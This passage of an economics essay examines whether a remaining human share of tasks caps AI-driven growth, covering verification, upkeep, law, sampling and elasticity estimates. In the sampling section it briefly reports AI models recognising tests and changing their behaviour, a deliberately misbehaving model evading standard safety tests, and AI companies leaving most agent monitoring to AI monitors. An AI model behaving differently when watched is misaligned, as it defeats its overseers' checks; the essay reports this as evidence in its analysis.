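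This argument resembles the inspection rule, under which every $1,000 of output needs an hour of human work. Catalini and colleagues write that economic value will be "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth". But their formula for output has no such cap. It combines human checking with verified machine work at σ equal to 1, a value they chose for simplicity. Output can therefore grow without limit as machine work grows. Suppose checking earns 5 percent of income, and both the amount of checking and the verifiable share stay constant. The formula then implies that growth settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, as in Trammell and Korinek's example with natural resources. Output would have a ceiling only if σ were below 1, or if the verifiable share fell as machine work increased. That share could fall if checkers' wages rose faster than the amount firms would pay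 for checks.

The cost formula also counts waiting as work. Software can report a coding error within milliseconds, but finding out whether an investment in a new company was good can take years. Catalini and colleagues multiply the checker's wage by this waiting time because the checker remains responsible for the outcome. But one investor can wait for the results of a hundred investments at once. When results take years to appear, the limit is closer to a fixed delay than to an amount of human work, and a fully automated economy would also have to wait for those results.

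The size of the remaining human part also depends on the definition of human work. Catalini and colleagues count a check as machine work once a computer can do it, for example by running a test on new code, so human checking includes only what nobody has yet automated. They expect some of it to last, but their definition allows it to shrink towards zero.

The number of people able to check work could also shrink. People often learn to judge work by doing junior jobs, so automating those jobs could leave too few experts later. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions, so this may have begun there. A shortage of experts would lower the output ceiling even if the list of human tasks stayed the same. But today's experts are also turning their knowledge into data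 that train AI, which could shorten the list.

### AI that goes out of date

People may also have to keep AI up to date as the world changes. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where some people produce goods and services and others keep AI reliable. The second group writes standards for good answers, audits AI's work and deals with unusual cases. Their work builds up a stock of AI capability, part of which goes out of date each year. Software updates break old tests, users make new kinds of requests, and new laws change what counts as a correct answer.

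In the long run, the share of workers who do this upkeep is:

upkeep share = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

Here δ is the fraction of AI capability that goes out of date each year, and r is the interest rate. A 1 percent increase in capability raises output by γ percent, and a 1 percent increase in capital raises it by α percent. The share of workers doing upkeep is above zero whenever capability is useful and δ is above zero. For example, if δ is 30 percent, r is 5 percent, γ is 0.05 and α is 0.35, then 6.2 percent of workers do upkeep. Ansari and colleagues get 5 to 7 percent from their calibration. If δ were 3 percent instead, the share in the example would still be 2.8 percent.

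This result also depends on the model's assumption that only people can do the upkeep. If AI could detect that a law had changed and revise its own standards, δ could stay high while the human share fell to zero. Because the world keeps changing, there is good reason to expect that AI will always need upkeep, but less reason to expect that people will always provide it.

Even if people always did the upkeep, it might not slow growth. Many users can share one set of standards, and in the model the amount of upkeep depends on how much capability the economy has, not on how much it produces. Ten times as much machinery raises output but leaves the upkeep share unchanged. The human input is therefore a fixed total, like the national board of 100,000 people.

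That would change if growth kept creating new kinds of work, each with its own standards. Ansari and colleagues expect new kinds of work to keep appearing. If the number of kinds doubled whenever output doubled, upkeep per unit of output would be constant and could limit growth. We can't judge from the model how likely this is. In its long-run state, the economy doesn't grow, and more than nine tenths of workers still do ordinary production.

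### Laws, liability and customers

People could also keep doing tasks that AI does just as well. If the law requires human involvement, the effect on growth depends on what the law requires people to do. A law that a human committee must approve every new AI model would mainly add a delay, because the number of models needn't rise with output. Senior staff at AI companies still control the most consequential decisions of this kind, including starting expensive training runs and releasing models, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). A law that only human judges may decide cases would instead reserve a share of tasks for people. A law that a doctor must spend ten minutes on every diagnosis would require a fixed amount of human work per unit of output, at least in medicine.

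Liability seems less likely to require much human time. When an AI system causes harm, victims need someone to sue who can pay, and that can be a company with enough money. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell insurance against bad outcomes from AI. An insurer could cover a million contracts without a million people reading them, so the total human input could stay nearly fixed as output grows. If the law made a named engineer or lawyer personally responsible for reading each piece of work, however, human input would rise in proportion to output.

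Even then, the law could still require human review while the work involved shrank. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the volume and speed of AI output force reviewers either to approve it without proper scrutiny or to hand the review to more AI. If a reviewer signed a thousand documents an hour, the law would do little to limit growth or protect anyone.

Work that customers want a person to do is harder to automate, because a better machine doesn't satisfy that preference. Catalini and colleagues expect some people to earn their living from status and human connection. People could keep a fixed share of tasks this way if demand for human care or entertainment grows in proportion to everything else customers buy. If that demand levels off as customers get richer, the work is what Restrepo calls supplementary, and growth can continue without more of it.

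Companies have a growing incentive to remove the remaining human steps. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 50 of human work and 50 of machine work. Saving one day of human work shortens the project by 1 percent. If machines later do their part almost instantly and people need only two days, saving one of those days doubles the project's speed. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push AI companies to remove every human step from their research, and report that the companies expect to do so in 2027 or 2028. A law could stop them, but it would last only as long as people continued to want it.

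### Automatic checks and samples

Computers can take over the checking of mathematical proofs. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. Nobody has to read the proof to know it is correct, so a 100,000-line proof needs no more human checking than a 100-line one. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem matches what they meant to prove, so human work would grow with the number of theorems but not with the length of their proofs.

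Few other activities have such an exact standard. A program can calculate whether a bridge design will carry a given load, but it can't as easily determine whether a lesson was good or whether a company should enter a new market.

Where no automatic check exists, people can check a random sample. The precision of the estimated error rate depends on the size of the sample, and hardly at all on the total amount of work. If people check 3,000 randomly chosen pieces of AI's work and find no faults, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 pieces are faulty, whether AI produced a hundred thousand pieces or a hundred million. With sampling, the total amount of checking can therefore stay fixed as output grows.

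Sampling works poorly against rare disasters, though. Among 100 million pieces of work, a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100,000 faulty ones, and a single fault could be catastrophic. A sample could also mislead if AI behaved better when a check was likely. Pistillo and colleagues cite several studies in which AI models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour.

AI companies already leave most monitoring of their agents to other AI systems. At Anthropic, these monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week as potentially harmful, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged records. OpenAI's figures imply that 0.001 to 0.01 percent of its coding agents' records went on to further review. These figures cover monitoring for harmful behaviour, not how often people check the quality of the work, but they show that human monitoring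 needn't increase in proportion to machine work.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, work that nobody verifies adds nothing to output. That seems too strong, since companies that read little of their agents' activity are still producing better AI. Catalini and colleagues would answer that the damage is hidden and will show up later. They also doubt that AI can safely check AI, because similar systems may miss the same errors. This worry has some support, as Pistillo and colleagues report that standard safety tests failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. So companies can reduce human checking very quickly, but we don't yet know how much they can reduce it safely.

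### Choosing which experiments to run

Choosing what to study is another task that people might keep. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this ability by giving AI models eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist harmful requests. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

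Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts tried each problem, with the same coding agent and the same amount of computing. The experts had no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared the models with the best expert attempt on each problem.

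Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best attempts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A researcher with that advantage would need about 17 hours of computing to match the best expert's result from 40. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

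The models' final scores have improved more slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored how much computing the models used, performance relative to the experts doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So the recent gains have mostly been in reaching a given result sooner, which still helps a laboratory that is short of computing for experiments. Both trends are based on only eight problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn chose because they gave quick feedback and were easy to score. The models also didn't have to decide which problems were worth studying.

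*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing that decision, and its results are much less favourable to AI. It compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the choices of human researchers in the same fields. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the general directions researchers were working on than at turning those into the specific approaches researchers went on to try. The performance of groups up to 17 times larger still levelled off well below the human level.

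But this test measures how closely AI's choices match people's. An agent would get no credit for proposing a better approach that no one had tried. In *IdeaTaste*, models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than later models, even though the later ones might have seen the answers in training. The later models may have worse judgement or may just choose differently. To tell which, someone would have to carry out the proposals and compare the results.

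Researchers who use AI every day also report that design is harder to hand over than running experiments. Nine of the people who built ZGCM-1, an openly published AI model for mathematics and search, rated how independently AI could do 11 kinds of work on a scale from 1 to 5. According to *ZGCM-1* (2026), the team put running and monitoring experiments at level 4. It put designing the model and its learning algorithm at level 2, where AI follows procedures that people specify. None of the nine rated either kind of design above level 3. Some technical work is also still too hard for AI. GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

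The *TasteVal* result makes it hard to argue that choosing experiments will always need people. The argument that research will keep needing people is stronger for choosing problems and inventing new kinds of design. AI has made less progress on these skills, but they are also harder to test.

### Human time per hour of AI work

At the leading AI companies, agents now work many more hours than people. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, agents working interactively with Anthropic's employees worked six hours for every hour the employees did. That is ten minutes of employee time per agent hour, which includes all the employees' work, not just supervising agents. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents did 5.7 days of work for each day of human work in November.

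These ratios don't measure how much human time the agents need. If Anthropic ran a hundred times as many agents with the same staff, human time per agent hour would fall from ten minutes to six seconds, even if the extra agents achieved nothing.

Output per person is more informative. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025, so human time per line of code had fallen by seven eighths. Wilmers and colleagues found gains outside engineering too, with sales staff closing more sales and the company processing more contracts. If AI needs a fixed amount of human work per unit of output, that amount can evidently fall a long way. But METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was only about twice as fast as before. Each line of code may have become less valuable,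 or other parts of research may now be holding progress back.

Human attention is already scarce in these companies. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast agents would make such a session only 1.25 times as fast, while removing the wait would make it five times as fast. But employees can run several sessions at once, so the waiting delays each job without necessarily reducing the total work done.

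Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Instead, employees build tools that show them what the agents are doing. Building these tools is a new human task created by AI, and it partly offsets the tasks AI has taken over.

Anthropic's ratings of its own research work, from 0 to 5 for each category, measure the change more directly. In more than 90 percent of the work, AI does at least large parts of the job under close human direction. In 26 percent, up from about 1 percent in early 2026, AI leads and people supervise only at a high level. The share that AI doesn't lead therefore fell from about 99 to 74 percent in about half a year. If it kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would shrink by about 44 percent a year. That is slower than the 69 percent that Tadepalli estimated for the human-only share from METR's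 time horizons, but far faster than the 1.7 percent that Jones and Tonetti counted in US business.

The comparison is rough because people still supervise the work that AI leads. Globaia, summarising METR's recent assessment of Anthropic, reports that research there has sped up mainly because AI helps researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. In one Anthropic project, though, people's only meaningful contribution was setting the direction.

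Ordinary firms seem to be much further behind. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic economist Peter McCrory had found no US occupation in which Claude handled every task. Anthropic also studied about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that agents did more good work for users who understood the subject better. The agents replaced some of the coding but not the expertise, although the newest models came out after the study ended.

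In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans points out that automating most of a job can change what remains. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend more time on strategy and do it better, which strengthens a weak link without automating it. A hospital whose AI reads scans might have some radiologists spend all their time with patients and other doctors, while other staff monitor the AI. Gans also expects automation to come in jumps, because automating one task can make automating the next more worthwhile. The human share could therefore hardly change for several years and then fall suddenly.

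### Whether the last tasks go

Firms can hand over either less work or more work than AI does well. By one measure that Anthropic cites, language models could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90 percent in office and administrative work. Anthropic measures actual use separately, because firms may lack the right software, need legal approval or distrust the results. Firms can also hand over too much. Pistillo and colleagues quote an AI company's warning that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

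Even with a perfect measure of average automation, we couldn't tell whether the last tasks will be automated. Suppose people now do half of all tasks in each of two economies. In the first, the human share halves every year. In the second, people always keep 2 percent of tasks, and only the other 48 percent halves every year.

| Years from now | Human share if it keeps halving | Human share if people always keep 2 percent |
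|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 26% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 8% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 2.05% |

For the first three years, the difference is less than 2 percentage points, too small for ratings by a company's own staff to detect reliably. But by year 10, if σ is 0.3 and all freed workers move to the remaining tasks, the ceiling would be about 54,000 times the original output and still rising in the first economy, compared with about 260 times in the second, where it could never exceed 270 times.

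Averages weighted by staff time, such as Anthropic's, can also mislead. When AI takes over a task completely, people stop spending time on it, so the task would drop out of an average with up-to-date weights. That average could then stay the same while the human part shrank. An average with weights fixed at an earlier date would leave out tasks that people have taken on since, such as monitoring AI agents.

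The evidence also comes mostly from AI companies, which may not be typical. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work, because it happens on computers, has many clear measures of success and offers companies a large competitive advantage. Rapid automation there is weak evidence about nursing or construction. Its pace also depends partly on how quickly companies choose to hand work over. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down.

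Chan and colleagues found no data on which research tasks are likely to stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would limit progress. The slowest categories would be more informative than the average. If model design stayed at level 2 for years while everything else reached level 5, we would have good reason to suspect a lasting human part. If every category kept rising, including those that started last, a lasting human part would look less likely. Epoch AI has rated more than 60 AI research tasks, and repeating those ratings could provide such evidence, although they are Epoch AI's judgements of what AI can do rather than records of what companies have handed over to it.

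## How far machine work can make up for scarce human work

If people always kept 2 percent of tasks and all freed workers moved to them, output could reach about 270 times its original level with σ at 0.3, and 2,500 times with σ at 0.5. So to estimate how far output could grow, we would need to know both which tasks would stay human and how well machine work can make up for a shortage of human work.

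The table shows how much the ceiling on output depends on σ when people keep 1 percent of tasks and all freed workers move to those tasks. The middle columns give the ceiling as a multiple of starting output. The last column gives the longest time that output could grow by 20 log points a year from its 2023 level.

| σ | Ceiling, starting from an economy where people do everything | Ceiling, starting from the US economy of 2023 | Most years of fast growth from 2023 |
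|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 19 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 720 | 85 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 620 | 32 |
| 0.61 | 134,000 | 4,500 | 42 |
| 0.83 | 580 billion | 480 million | 100 |
| 1 or more | none | none | no limit |

σ affects the height of the ceiling far more than the length of the boom. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.61 makes the first ceiling almost 190 times as high but adds only about 20 years of fast growth, because an economy growing that quickly soon reaches even a much higher ceiling. When σ is close to 1, even rounding matters. If σ were exactly five sixths instead of 0.83, the first ceiling would be a trillion instead of 580 billion.

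### Three different elasticities

Most models of AI and growth borrow their value of σ from estimates of something else, so it helps to separate three elasticities.

The elasticity between tasks, such as laboratory tests and time with a doctor, is the σ in the ceiling formula. The elasticity between capital and labour measures how much more machinery per worker firms use when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. If a 1 percent rise in relative wages leads them to use 0.5 percent more, this elasticity is 0.5. The elasticity between computing and researchers measures how well an AI company can replace experiments on its chips with more thinking, or the reverse.

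Economists have estimated the elasticity between capital and labour thousands of times. This elasticity is usually higher than the elasticity between tasks, because firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. Suppose machines do 60 percent of tasks, the tasks are otherwise alike, the elasticity between them (σ) is 0.3, and wages double relative to the cost of machines. If machines kept the same tasks, firms would use 23 percent more machinery per worker. If the higher wages also led firms to raise the share of tasks done by machines to 64 percent, machinery per worker would rise by 46 percent. An economist who saw only wages and machinery would estimate an elasticity of about 0.55.

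Over a long period, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) can differ even more from the elasticity between capital and labour. In the simulation by Jones and Tonetti where the human share falls towards zero, σ stays at 0.3, yet capital's share of income settles at a constant level, as we would expect if the elasticity between capital and labour were 1. So an elasticity close to 1 for the whole economy wouldn't show that machines can easily make up for missing human tasks.

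### Estimates for capital and labour

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is hard to measure because technology also changes firms' demand for each. *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) illustrates this with US data. Between 1987 and 2021, capital grew 1.7 percent a year faster than labour in the private sector, while wages grew only 0.9 percent a year faster than the cost of capital. If technology had improved capital and labour equally, the elasticity would be about 1.9. But the same figures fit an elasticity of 0.5 if labour's effectiveness grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than capital's. Economists showed in the 1970s that it is impossible to determine from such data alone which explanation is right.

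An elasticity of 0.5 also implies that capital became less effective over the period. The elasticity would have to be above 1.38 for neither capital nor labour to have become less effective. Errors in official statistics are unlikely to explain the apparent decline, because with an elasticity of 0.5, productivity would have had to grow by 1.2 percent a year from 2004 to 2021 instead of the measured 0.3 percent. Like Jones and Tonetti, Young attributes the apparent decline in capital's effectiveness to automation.

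Young estimates an elasticity between capital and labour of about one half, using data on 61 US industries. To separate the elasticity from changes in technology, Young assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital, labour and purchased inputs are unrelated to one another, and calls this assumption "heroic". Relaxing it after estimating the elasticities hardly changed the other conclusions, but Young points out that this doesn't prove the assumption right.

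Jones and Tonetti cite an earlier version of these estimates, 0.4 to 0.5, as an upper limit on σ between tasks, but the estimates may be closer to σ itself. Young's method counts a transfer of tasks from people to machines as a change in the productivity of capital and labour, not as substitution between them. If the method separates the two successfully, the estimates measure substitution with the tasks held fixed, which is the σ in the ceiling formula, and 0.5 would be a better value than 0.3.

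Most earlier estimates of the elasticity are below 1, including about three quarters of the 3,186 that Sebastian Gechert and colleagues collected from 121 studies in a 2022 survey. The survey also found signs that researchers had published too few low estimates. According to Young, correcting for this gives about 0.5, whereas Jones and Tonetti cite the same survey for a mean of 0.3. The survey also examined researchers' choice of methods, so the lower figure may include further corrections.

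Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. This is the lowest of the estimates they cite for the elasticity between capital and labour, which go up to 0.7. Their choice is reasonable if automation raised those estimates well above σ, but nobody has measured how much it raised them.

*GATE* starts from a different survey, the source of the range from 0.45 to 0.87 that Erdil and Besiroglu cite. Epoch AI converts both ends of this range into the exponent ρ of the CES formula and takes roughly the average, −0.65, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.61. If people keep 1 percent of tasks, this σ puts the ceiling at about 130,000 times the original output. Averaging the two elasticities directly would have given a σ of 0.66 and a ceiling of about 760,000 times. Users can choose any σ from one sixth to five sixths, which gives ceilings from about 250 times to a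 trillion times.

That survey covers capital and labour rather than tasks, so GATE's default is too high if Jones and Tonetti are right that automation pushes such estimates up. According to Tadepalli, Korinek and Suh's 0.5 and the 0.67 in Davidson's takeoff model also draw on estimates for capital and labour. The common use of values between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore weaker evidence for them than it seems.

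Whether capital can replace labour also depends on the kind of capital. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian (2026) uses data on nine European countries from 1996 to 2020 and finds that information technology and intellectual property together can replace labour, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, while traditional capital such as buildings complements it.

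Jerbashian's result is the best evidence here for a high elasticity, because AI resembles information technology more than buildings. But information technology is also the kind of capital that most often takes over new tasks, so the result may show how quickly software spreads to new work rather than how well it makes up for the work that people still do.

### Cheaper computers and their share of income

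Computers have become far cheaper, and their share of US income has fallen from 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent since the dot-com boom, as Jones and Tonetti would expect if σ is below 1.

The size of the fall is harder to reconcile with a low σ. Suppose the price of computing had halved every two and a half years since 2000, relative to other prices, and computers had taken over no new tasks. After 25 years, computing would be about a thousand times cheaper, and computers' share of income would have fallen to about 0.14 percent with σ at 0.5, or about 0.04 percent with σ at 0.3. σ would have to be about 0.95 to explain the actual fall to 3.0 percent without any new tasks.

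Computers have taken over many new tasks since 2000, which probably explains most of the difference. But we can't work out σ without knowing how much income those tasks brought in. The falling share is therefore good evidence that σ is below 1, but we can't use it to tell whether σ is closer to 0.3 or 0.8.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looks for signs of a high elasticity in the whole US economy. He defines a singularity as the point where growth passes 20 percent a year. His model reaches that point if rapidly improving information technology can replace labour with an elasticity above 1. When the elasticity is 1.25 and capital improves by 10 percent a year, growth explodes after about 70 years.

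An economy on this path should show several signs long before growth explodes. The table gives the results from the article's 2017 draft; the final version was published in 2021.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Did the US data show it? |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear, it was close to 1 |
| Productivity growth speeding up | No |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, but a singularity would be about a century away |
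| Capital growing faster and faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology and intellectual property making up more of the capital stock | Yes, but a singularity would be more than a century away |
| Fast productivity growth in other industries, which would suggest that statistics miss improvements in information technology | No |

The dates are simple extrapolations. Capital's share of income had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80 percent in about 2100. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent at that level.

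Nordhaus also found that, across 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This shift, known as the Baumol effect, has slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

These tests show no sign that a singularity was close as of about 2015, but they are weak evidence about σ between tasks. Capital's share could rise because machines take over tasks faster, even if σ is 0.3. Growth in the simulation takes about 70 years to explode, so ordinary growth so far is compatible with an elasticity above 1. The data also end before AI could do much of the work it does now.

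### Computing and researchers in AI laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) directly estimated the elasticity between computing and researchers. They wanted to know whether AI could keep improving itself if companies had unlimited AI researchers but a fixed number of chips for experiments. If the elasticity is above 1, better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, for example by choosing them more carefully. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and improvement can explode only if new ideas get easier to find as AI advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

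The method estimates the elasticity from how companies respond to prices. A company that wants the most research for its money will use more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. If a 1 percent fall in the price of computing relative to wages leads to a 2 percent rise in computing per employee, the elasticity is 2.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. They took wages from financial statements where they could and otherwise estimated them from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. They priced computing at the cost of renting the chips each company probably had. They had no direct data on how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always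 a third of what the companies used for training. That ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

The first version of the model counts all the computing used for research and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between computing and researchers, which makes them strong substitutes. The second version counts only how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more thinking can't make up for missing experiments at all.

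A simplified example shows how the same history can produce both results. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company responds by using 400 times as much computing per researcher. That looks like strong substitution, with an elasticity of about 2.6. But suppose the company's largest models need 400 times as much computing as before. An experiment on a model of the largest size then costs 40 times as much as it used to, and each researcher still runs the same number of them. The company hasn't replaced experiments with researchers despite the higher price, so the elasticity between researchers and experiments is zero.

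The first version is closer to the truth if small experiments can predict what will work in large models, because a company then doesn't need bigger experiments every time its models grow. The second is closer if improvements often fail at full scale.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with parts of the data and with a different way of calculating computing prices:

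| Data | Elasticity, counting all research computing | Elasticity, counting experiments at the largest scale |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as similar to the main ones. But with different prices, even the first version gives an estimate of 0.89, and a value below 1 means that computing and researchers are complements. The estimate of 1.49 is also too imprecise to rule out values below 1.

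The second version has a more basic problem because it assumes that research computing is always a third of training computing, which implies that every company could run the same number of large experiments every year. The regression also holds training computing constant, so relative prices can explain only differences in staff numbers. The estimate near zero therefore contains almost no information about how companies change their number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much over time.

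Even a precise estimate wouldn't tell us how much a small human share limits research, because the study compares thinking with experiments, and a fully automated laboratory would need experiments too. We would need the elasticity of substitution between research tasks done by AI and those done by people. Tadepalli reports that no estimate of it exists and therefore runs simulations with values from 0 to 0.83.

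### Beyond the range of the data

All these estimates come from economies or companies where people still did much of the work. In Young's data, workers earned 59 percent of income, and capital grew by less than 80 percent relative to labour over 34 years. The ceiling formula applies such estimates to an economy where machines do hundreds of times as much work as people. No economist has observed how firms behave when human work is that scarce.

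σ could also change along the way. Growiec and Mućk (2015) developed production formulas in which the elasticity changes as capital becomes more plentiful relative to labour, and fitted them to US data since the Second World War. If σ rose above 1 and stayed there as machine work grew, output would have no ceiling. If σ fell instead, output would level off sooner than the table suggests.

σ could well be higher in the long run than the estimates. As human work became scarcer, its price would rise, and firms would have more reason to redesign their work to need less of it. A hospital with too few doctors could have AI collect each patient's history, order tests and prepare the options, leaving the doctor only the final decision. Customers could also switch to goods and services that need less human work. Such changes can take years, so estimates from yearly data may miss many of them.

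However, the last human tasks may be unusually hard to do without. Firms will probably first automate the tasks that are easy to separate from the rest of the work, and laws are most likely to reserve for people the decisions that nobody can skip. The CES formula does not capture this because it uses the same σ for every pair of tasks. Suppose σ is 0.61 for most tasks, but a tenth of the last 1 percent consists of approvals that have to increase in step with output. Even if the entire workforce worked only on approvals, output could reach only 1,000 times its original level, instead of the 134,000 times that the formula gives. A ceiling calculated from a reliable estimate of the average σ could therefore still be far too high.

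Experiments could test this more directly than historical data can. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers. An AI company could run a similar trial on human work by randomly assigning some teams far fewer human hours but as much AI work as they wanted. If those teams progressed almost as fast as the others, machine work would be making up for the lost human hours. Cutting human time to 1 percent of its usual level would come closer to a nearly automated economy than any existing data do. However, a trial lasting a few months would miss the slower ways firms can reorganise.
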